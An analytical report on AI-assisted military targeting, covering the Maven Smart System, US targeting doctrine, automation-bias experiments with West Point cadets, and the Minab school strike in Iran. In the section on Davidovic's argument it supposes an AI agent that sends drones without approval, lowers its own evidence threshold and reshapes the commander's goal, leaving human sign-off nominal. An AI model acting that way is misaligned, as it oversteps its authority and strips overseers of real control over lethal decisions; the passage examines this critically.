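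Scarcity keeps other decisions at higher command levels. HCSS reports that limited stocks have constrained Ukraine's use of ATACMS and air-launched missiles. If a force has twelve such missiles left, a brigade commander may reasonably want one for the radar that threatens his troops, while the theatre commander needs all twelve for bridges and command posts, so someone who can see both needs has to choose. Cheap drones create less of this problem, which is one reason a duty officer can send three after a single soldier.

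Allies have the same problem across national boundaries. Tollast and colleagues warn that two countries whose systems aren't connected could both fire expensive missiles at the same target. One might also attack a site that the other had ruled out because of the risk to civilians.

Some sites are sensitive even when nobody expects a strike on them to cause escalation. Russian drone crews might use a mobile phone mast that Ukrainian troops and civilians also depend on. A captured power station may be worth more intact, and destroying a cultural landmark could divide an alliance. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO members argued over whether to bomb Serbian infrastructure or concentrate on Serbian forces. Faster software can help refer such a site to a minister sooner, but the governments still have to agree on whether to strike it.

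### Many strikes without a plan

Tollast and colleagues object that fast, decentralised strikes could wear an enemy down without defeating it, because each unit would attack the targets it can see and none would attack what holds the enemy's forces together.

For example, a brigade that is losing vehicles to enemy drones will naturally want to find and kill the drone crews. But a reconnaissance drone that is looking for the crews can't also look for the depot that supplies them. NATO doctrine assigns deeper targets to corps and divisions, which might destroy the drones in storage or bomb a railway bridge so that the crews can't get within range. Tollast and colleagues cite some evidence from Ukraine and NATO exercises that reconnaissance does drift towards less important targets.

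The course of the war fits this objection, but doesn't prove it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* reports that neither side has been able to manoeuvre on a large scale since late 2023. Drones endanger anything that moves within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front. HCSS found Ukraine less effective against targets roughly 40 to 400 kilometres behind the front than against those close to it. It blames shortages of missiles and the difficulty of building medium-range drones. A more centralised army would have had the same shortages.

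Attrition may also be a sensible aim for the smaller side. One Ukrainian drone operator told HCSS that his forces needed to kill five Russians for every soldier they lost "in order to survive". For a defender, bringing the attacker almost to a standstill is a considerable success. The objection is stronger for an army that has to retake ground, because its infantry needs the enemy's artillery, supplies and reserves to fail at the same time and in the same place.

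Decentralised striking is also harder to coordinate. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* argues that splitting a force into many small parts creates more complexity for the people who must make them work together. Ten units that all coordinate directly with one another have 45 pairs to manage, and forty units have 780. With a shared map, forty units need only forty connections, one each. Delta also records when a howitzer was first seen, which units have attacked it and how often, so the next crew can avoid wasting a drone on a wreck.

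This prevents duplication, but it doesn't show a crew that the bridge matters more than the howitzer. Higher commanders can influence the crew's choice without approving each strike, by deciding where reconnaissance drones fly, which targets come first and who gets the long-range missiles. For example, a corps commander who needs the bridge destroyed can let a brigade attack any drone crew it finds, but take away half the drones the brigade would use to search for those crews.

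## What changes when software proposes the targets?

A corps commander can send drones to look for a bridge instead of enemy drone crews, but somebody still has to watch the video. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces had more cameras than analysts, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that AI could look at the footage first.

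The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, grew out of that project. It now covers most of the process from spotting a vehicle to ordering a strike. US forces use it in every regional command, and the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to fund it permanently, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports. The Army is also adding it to training and education, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026).

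### From a yellow box to a strike

Suppose the missile launcher from the first section is back under its trees, and a headquarters is using Maven to find it. Most public knowledge of the system comes from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir's material and interviews. These show more about how Maven is meant to work than about how tired staff use it in a war.

In the first step, detection, computer-vision models scan the drone's video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. People choose beforehand what the software searches for. *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024) describes a team of five from a National Guard artillery brigade who used Maven at an air base in Qatar. The software filtered the data by parameters that users had set, and an analyst received the results in near real time.

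The analyst must then judge whether the box contains a launcher, a fuel truck or a decoy. Checking a box the model has drawn is easier than noticing that one is missing. If the model overlooks a school bus behind the trees, nothing on the screen prompts the analyst to look for it. The models also work better in some conditions than in others. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

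The next step, fusion, combines the video with other data on one map. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Analysts still have to judge whether the sources really support each other. A radio signal and a long vehicle in the same place look like two pieces of evidence for a launcher, but the enemy may have parked a decoy there and fitted it with a transmitter.

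So far the launcher is only a detection. A person nominates it as a target by moving it into a targeting workflow. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described the steps as "left click, right click, left click" in a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*. Stanley has said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The software saves that labour, but staff still have to check the launcher against the commander's aims, the law and the rules of engagement.

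Someone must also decide how urgent the launcher is compared with the other targets on the list. Little is public about how far Maven ranks the targets themselves. To match a target to a weapon, an algorithm in Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could carry out the strike, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike.

None of those three figures measures the risk to the village. The fastest option might be a jet with a heavy bomb, while a slower aircraft carries a smaller bomb that would keep expected casualties within the commander's limit. An officer who simply takes the first option on the list lets whoever designed the ranking decide what matters most.

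Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer who now advises the defence industry, wants doctrine to specify when a person must intervene. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he rules out AI methods whose proposals can't be explained, because a commander has to be able to justify an attack. He also warns that a general-purpose language model may misinterpret military terms. For example, the Army uses "destroy" to mean that a target can't perform its function for the rest of the mission, not just that it is physically damaged.

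In the last step, approval, Maven passes the request along the chain of command, and once the holder of engagement authority agrees, a user can order the strike from the same screen. Armed forces can choose to automate much of what follows. Palantir representatives gave Janes an example in which the software sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to release the missile to confirm the engagement. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet, according to Rozouvan in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. If these accounts, which come from the product's supplier, are accurate, the pilot can still refuse to fire but may know little about the launcher beyond what the message contains.

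A person can therefore make a judgement at every step, but has less reason to spend long on any one step. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurement of either.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the best-known claim about the system, Probasco reports that a cell of about 20 people using it could match the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled fleeting targets during the Iraq war that began in 2003.

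Probasco's team at Georgetown University interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The comparison includes no figures for the number of targets, the minutes spent on each, wrong identifications or harm to civilians, so it is unclear in what respect the two cells performed equally well. General Michael Kurilla, who led the corps, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, but a cell can become much more efficient and still make as many mistakes per target as before.

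The conditions also differed. The cell in Iraq worked against a real enemy, while Scarlet Dragon started with simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets. Some of the labour may have shifted to people outside the targeting cell. At least 21 software and AI companies helped develop the system, and a full comparison would count the people who build, train and maintain it.

The claim also changed when it was repeated. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, whereas the hundredfold difference in Probasco's comparison is in staff.

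Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to attack or dismiss a target. One officer making all of them would have 3.6 seconds per decision, and twenty officers sharing the work would have 72 seconds.

Even careful approvers would let more mistakes through at that rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of proposed targets are wrong and approvers catch four out of five. Roughly two wrong targets a week would get through at 30 proposals a day, which is about as many targets as NATO could handle over Libya, compared with ten an hour at 1,000 proposals an hour.

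### Delegation and micromanagement

Software like Maven makes it easier to delegate engagement authority, and also easier to take it back.

Maven eases the shortage of trained staff that makes it hard to delegate in a large war. Without it, Probasco explains, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and other fire don't have easy access to satellite images. The small team in Qatar that Lyddane describes could send targeting information digitally to its brigade's fire-control staff in Jordan. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports another case in which a subordinate unit's staff could plan strikes at the same time as the corps targeting section because both used Maven.

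But the general can see the same map. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces mission command to the nineteenth century, when distances and speeds became too great for one commander to direct a battle centrally. A general who can follow each engagement on a screen may think this reason no longer applies. The article cites a 1990s prediction that mission command would not outlive the last company command without digital equipment, and more recent warnings about micromanagement. In 2001, drone video allowed a lawyer in Florida to object to a strike in Afghanistan. Maven could give headquarters a similar view of many engagements at once.

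Nobody can follow 300 engagements a day closely, but a general could step into the four or five that catch his attention. Junior officers wouldn't know in advance which ones those would be, and some might wait for a call that never came. To prevent this, a commander could write down which decisions the captain can make without being overruled, and then not intervene in them even when he can see them on the screen.

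Headquarters can also influence strikes without approving them. If its staff raise the level of certainty required to show a detection on the map, or remove a type of vehicle from the search, every brigade's list of possible targets changes. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that junior leaders will tend to follow AI recommendations without further scrutiny, especially under time pressure. If so, the people who configure a captain's software partly make the decisions that the army has delegated to the captain.

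The article's answer, much like Hart's "command rheostat", is that commanders should vary between central and delegated control according to the mission.

### The American doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine, the American counterpart of the NATO doctrine described in the first section. The new text isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new text and described it in a June article carried by NDTV.

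According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The human would then be on the loop rather than in it. The chapter also says that the speed of future wars and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

The doctrine also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they use.

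A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice and the new chapter looks ahead, so the two don't conflict. But the official didn't say which decisions are critical. If confirming that a vehicle is a launcher isn't one of them, software could take over that step and the statement would still be true.

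On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Stanley said it would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. Earlier that month, President Trump had directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

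According to the article carried by NDTV, a presidential memorandum issued in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its rules on autonomous weapons. At the time, the rules required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The deadline fell in early September, so that wording may have changed since.

An update would also have to deal with definitions. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) pointed to a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters for a program like Maven because a policy that covers only the weapon may not apply to the software that proposed the target.

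### Davidovic's argument about AI agents

Some of Maven's newer tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, says these models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends.

Anthropic supplied the model, Claude. According to CSIS, the company refused to remove contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, which fire without a person's approval. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that language models can make a person's approval meaningless even when it is still given.

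Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, is concerned with agents. These are programs in which a language model receives a goal, plans the steps, uses other tools to carry them out, checks the results and repeats until it reaches the goal.

Suppose the task force commander types "find the loaded launchers near the river". With older software, engineers had to define such a search in advance, but an agent can make its own plan. If radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 miles per hour and a camera gives 38, the agent may treat both readings as the same truck. If it needs more evidence, it can send another drone without anyone's approval. If its records show that tree shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle last week, it may accept a lower level of confidence this time. It then reports a launcher, and the commander approves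 a strike.

By then the agent has taken over what Davidovic calls initiative and interpretation. Initiative includes deciding what to do next and when to consult a person. Interpretation means working out what the commander's words and the data mean. Agents can also divide a goal into smaller ones and reorder them as the situation changes, so they may pursue something slightly different from what the commander intended.

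Her argument has four steps:

1. Governments and experts broadly agree that people must exercise judgement over the use of force, for reasons such as safety and responsibility.
2. At a minimum, human judgement should be a key part of the explanation for why a force struck one target and not another.
3. Much of that explanation lies in how someone selected and combined the data.
4. If an agent did that work, the commander's approval explains too little to meet the requirement.

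Davidovic considers the objection that people exercised their judgement earlier, when they designed and tested the agent. She agrees that a person needn't decide every step, but thinks the earlier judgement is too remote. An agent that changes its plans and draws on new memories may produce a result that its developers can't explain and the commander's intentions don't account for.

How remote the engineers' judgement is from the result depends partly on the design. If they write a fixed rule that stops the agent from reporting a launcher without live video from a second sensor, their judgement helps explain the result. Davidovic herself recommends including some controls that a language model does not interpret.

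A person could also supervise the agent while it works, but Davidovic argues that it would make too many decisions for anyone to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI system to interpret them. She finds it hard to imagine how even a later review could avoid this problem. But analysts could estimate how often the agent was wrong without following its reasoning, by picking 50 of last week's targets at random and identifying them again from the original images. This would help more with safety than with responsibility, because it would not add human judgement to a strike that has already happened.

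Many military officers would object that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left his alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the police's omission is the main explanation for the mistake.

But the police officer in this comparison is human, and commanders relied on evidence selected by other people long before AI. If Ekelhof is right that intelligence personnel do most of the targeting work, the commander's judgement may not explain much about an ordinary strike either. With a human analyst, though, a commander can ask why she ruled out a fuel truck, and an investigator can later hold her to her answer. Davidovic argues that language models make such reasons harder to trace and responsibility harder to assign.

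Her argument is strongest when the person approving has no time to check the evidence behind the summary. A commander with 20 minutes can watch the drone video and ask what other vehicles were nearby, but one with 72 seconds can do little more than trust or reject the report.

It is also partly a forecast. Davidovic says it is unclear to what extent armed forces use agents like this. She knows of no public evidence that Lattice, a comparable command system made by the US company Anduril, has one at its core. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

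Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic. She would rather governments put more effort into testing and technical limits, and stop treating a final signature as the main safeguard.

### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

A person's approval is more useful if that person can recognise bad advice. People can rely on a recommendation more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject good advice from a machine (algorithm aversion). According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes did the latter before shooting down an airliner in 1988.

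In May 2025, the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for both errors. Each cadet classified ten pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the answer.

The experiment described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. It also randomly varied whether the advice was right. Some pictures hid an identifying feature completely, so the analysis of mistakes used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice for themselves.

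Horowitz and Kahn had already run the experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that automation bias varied with people's knowledge of AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. For the comparison with West Point, the researchers selected the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

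| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the third row adjust for age, sex, practice scores and participants' knowledge of and trust in AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. On this measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to adopt the AI's mistake.

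Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether it was described as a human or an AI made little difference. Neither description made a significant difference to the public group.

The gap between the groups may partly reflect how hard the public found the task. Their practice score of 52 per cent is about what guessing would produce with only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice, so some of what the study counts as bias may have been sensible. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

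The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. The study counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it. Its totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are close to the number of easy rounds in which anyone received AI advice, so they apparently include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who chose the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

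The comparison also doesn't establish that military education made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The public group came from nine countries and took part three years earlier. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, for a little course credit. West Point also selects its students, who may have been better at such tasks before they arrived.

Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow studied US cadets' attitudes to AI in 2024, and Lushenko published an experiment on trust in AI within the US military in 2025. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that military personnel trust AI in theory but have conservative views about how it should be used and overseen. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' own study had similar attitudes. They were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits than the public group, but also more worried about its dangers and less inclined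 to think it more accurate than people. These attitudes are reassuring, but an officer who holds them may still stop checking the software carefully when tired.

The picture experiments can't settle that either. Participants judged ten aircraft in a survey that took the cadets about 12 minutes, and no lives depended on their answers. An approver in a large war might face hundreds of real targets in a shift. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first. The experiments didn't test whether people notice something the software missed, like the school bus behind the trees.

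The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time. A system that an army would use should be right far more often, which could make its mistakes harder to catch. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has just confirmed 200 correct labels may be less alert to an error in the next one than a cadet looking at a tenth picture.

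Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants and more experienced officers, and studying teams in a laboratory. A test closer to real targeting would give such a team several hundred proposals over a twelve-hour shift, a few of them deliberately wrong, while a superior pressed for faster approvals.

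## What happened when AI-assisted targeting was used in Gaza and Iran?

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have both used AI-assisted targeting in large air campaigns, under much more pressure than cadets face in a survey. Governments and commanders also changed other things at about the same time, such as who could approve a strike and how long staff had to check a target, so it is hard to say which change led to which deaths.

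### Three changes in Gaza

Press accounts of the war in Gaza often treat three separate changes on the Israeli side as one. Software produced more targets, orders in October 2023 let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military accepted more civilian harm. The Israeli military disputes parts of these accounts.

The best-known programs are Gospel and Lavender. Kahn and colleagues describe them as decision support systems that generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants.

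Each of the three changes can increase civilian deaths in a different way. Extra proposals don't lead to more strikes if one general has to approve every strike and is already busy all day. Delegating approval allows more of the proposed strikes to go ahead. A higher limit on civilian harm allows strikes that an approver would otherwise have refused, and those strikes tend to kill more people.

An example with invented numbers shows how the changes combine. Suppose analysts propose 50 targets a day without the software and 200 with it. A senior officer can review 30 a day, while lower-ranking officers together can review all 200. Under a strict limit, approvers accept 40 per cent of the targets they review, and each strike kills an average of 0.5 civilians. Under a looser limit, they accept 90 per cent, and each strike kills an average of three.

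| Changes made | Strikes per day | Civilian deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| Software only | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation only | 20 | 10 |
| Looser limit only | 27 | 81 |
| Software and delegation | 80 | 40 |
| Software and looser limit | 27 | 81 |
| Delegation and looser limit | 45 | 135 |
| All three | 180 | 540 |

The three changes would add 0, 4 and 75 deaths a day if made separately, or 79 in total, but 534 if made together. With all three in place, removing the software would prevent 405 deaths a day, removing delegation would prevent 459, and restoring the strict limit would prevent 500. These three figures can't be added together, because their sum is more than twice the 534 deaths that the changes add.

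It is therefore more useful to ask how many people would have died without the software, if everything else had stayed the same, than to ask what share of the deaths it caused. The second question makes little sense even with perfect records. To answer the first for Gaza, an investigator would need to know not only the total number of deaths but also how each target was first proposed, who approved the strike, how many casualties the staff expected and how many were allowed that day.

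### Did reviewers have only seconds?

Early reports claimed that Lavender generated potential targets and that operators then had only seconds to decide on each one. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, citing 2024 reporting by Dwoskin. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. They make the point in a footnote to a study of American cadets and offer no new evidence from Gaza.

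The two accounts place the main decision at different command levels. If operators really had only seconds to review each target, that review was the weak point. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the weak point may have been an earlier decision about how sure the military had to be of a target.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a database contains 1,000 names that are each 95 per cent likely to belong to a combatant, and another 1,000 that are each 80 per cent likely. A commander who accepts only the first group can expect 50 wrong names, while one who accepts both can expect 250. Adding the second group doubles the list but increases the errors fivefold, even with the same software and the same review time per name.

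Both versions could be partly true, since a commander can accept weak evidence and also leave too little time to check it. More time would help only if reviewers could find information that wasn't already in the database.

### The opening of the Iran campaign

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Airwars found that more sites were targeted in the opening days than at the start of any other recent American or Israeli campaign, including the one in Gaza.

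General Kurilla, who developed Maven with the 18th Airborne Corps and later led Central Command, has said the command built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. He also said his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it against Iran. Lyngaas reports both remarks in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

Many of the first targets were probably identified long before the software existed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. He doesn't say how many targets were ready before the war, so it isn't clear how many of the first thousand came from that list and how many the software had newly proposed.

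Maven shortened the planning for the attack on Iran. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the school strike told Bloomberg that staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

Accounts of what Claude did are harder to reconcile. Lyngaas's sources say AI tools such as Claude went through the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents while Maven suggests targets and helps rank the options for hitting them. The Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV reports that language models help identify points of interest but do not directly create military targets.

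The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the strongest claim. It says, based on earlier reports, that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The United States struck about that many, but this doesn't establish that a language model chose them all, because "suggested" might also mean that the software retrieved known sites from an old list and put them in order.

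Public statements about who approved the strikes are vague. Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. Neither said which echelon approved which kind of target.

In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security staff say the Trump administration lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Their account fits the 2025 change to counter-terrorism strikes, but it doesn't establish who approved the first day's strikes on Iran.

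### The school in Minab

The deadliest known mistake of the campaign was a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, within about an hour of the first bombs. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives a timeline of the morning. At about 9:40, news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, and school staff began phoning parents to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that all schools were closing. Some children had left and others were still waiting when the missiles struck. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a provincial governor put the time of the strike at about 10:45.

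Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say that two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. The Associated Press found from satellite images that munitions had struck at least five buildings in the compound, but it couldn't verify how many hit the school.

Estimates of the number of dead also differ. By the end of the day, doctors at the local hospital thought they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably an undercount. The next day, state media reported about 150 deaths, and they later settled on 168. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, citing the New York Times in March, gave 175.

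| Source | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, 28 February | At least 108 |
| Iranian state media | 168 |
| TRT World, March | 175 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 |
| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150 |

The Airwars figure is the best supported, because the group spent months identifying victims and established 157 names. The victims named were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Iran's government restricted foreign journalists, shut down the internet and used the number 168 in its propaganda, but the top of the Airwars range is also 168.

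Some reports also confuse the total with the number of children. Lyngaas cites state media for a figure of at least 168 children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The missiles hit the building they were aimed at. Central Command's records still classified it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

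The building had changed years earlier, and the change was visible in satellite images. An Amnesty International analysis, cited by Livingstone, found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted outer walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to a Reuters report cited by Albergotti.

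One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use to develop targets. The Decoder reports this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

The Decoder also says that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone correcting the entry, and cites a New York Times report that they used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019, after the school's walls had gone up, and should have shown a building separated from the base. The age of the imagery alone would then not explain the mistake. Albergotti suggests that reviewers who had been told they were looking at a military site had little reason to doubt it unless they compared newer images with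 older ones.

The no-strike list, which should include schools, was one of two other checks that might have caught the error. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that staff cuts had stopped the centre from updating it.

The other was target vetting, an optional procedure in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them in this way. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the military had let targeting decline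 as a career during two decades of counter-terrorism.

### Did AI play a part?

Officials have given different answers during the inquiry about whether AI contributed to the mistake. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gathered the intelligence and analysed the images. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can compare far more images and documents than people can. Officials cited by Samaa TV also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Lyngaas later reported that it was still unclear whether AI had contributed.

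By September, officials involved in the inquiry had told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't explain why.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. According to the officials, people failed to correct the database, and other people then assumed the software would detect the error. This could have happened without Maven misreading a picture or inventing a target.

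Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as some of the cadets did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. If the officials are right, Minab was at least partly an error of omission. Adding another human approval may not prevent such errors if each approver assumes from the lack of a warning that a person or the software has already checked.

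Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how they are described in the contract.

After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says these functions have already caught some anomalies. The change suggests that the checks users had expected were technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

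A check of this kind needn't slow a campaign down much. Suppose it compared 1,000 proposed targets with recent images and public maps and flagged 5 per cent of them. At 20 minutes each, one person could review those 50 targets in about 17 hours, or three people could do it in a single shift. It is harder to predict how many schools the check would miss, and whether staff would look even less carefully at the other 950 targets.

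The evidence for over-reliance comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry, so outsiders can't check it. It also doesn't specify the software, since "the AI in Maven" could mean the image-recognition models, Claude or both. The narrower, established finding is that the school's entry passed through Maven with the wrong label and came out as a recommended target.

### Fewer people looking for civilians

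The Pentagon once had specialist teams that mapped the civilian population around targets, judged whether non-combatants were present and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration expanded these teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021.

Hegseth dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the combined staff of several teams fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. An official also told NPR that the command had only one person for this work.

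Officials involved in the inquiry said nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the remaining specialists out of planning. One person couldn't have examined 1,000 targets in a few days anyway.

It is uncertain whether a full team would have saved the school. Its members might have started from the same database and accepted that the building was military. But they would also have looked for schools nearby, and a search for schools in Minab could have shown them that the target was one.

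The Department of War Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, assessed whether the department had carried out its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) The report, dated 13 May, is not an investigation of Minab.

By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. It had written new policies, hired specialists and set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires. It had also begun training "red teams", whose members challenge a plan's assumptions to help avoid mistaken identifications.

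That month, the Army secretary and the Pentagon's acting policy chief separately proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. By April 2026, more than a year later, Hegseth had announced no decision on these proposals, but officials had begun to act as if he had. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm, specialists left or moved to other jobs, and the steering committee stopped meeting. By the plan's deadline at the end of September 2025, the department had not fully completed any of the 11 objectives.

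The inspector general concluded that the department might not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Senior officials only partly accepted the recommendations, and the Pentagon's policy chief rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, said the department was still meeting its legal obligations and that it had completed one objective by December 2024. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had provided no new evidence.

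The cuts don't explain all of the programme's problems, since the report also criticises slow hiring and poor guidance before 2025. By February 2025, five of the ten major commands had drafted their own policies, and Central Command's draft was still under review. Even without the cuts, the new safeguards might have been unfinished when the war began.

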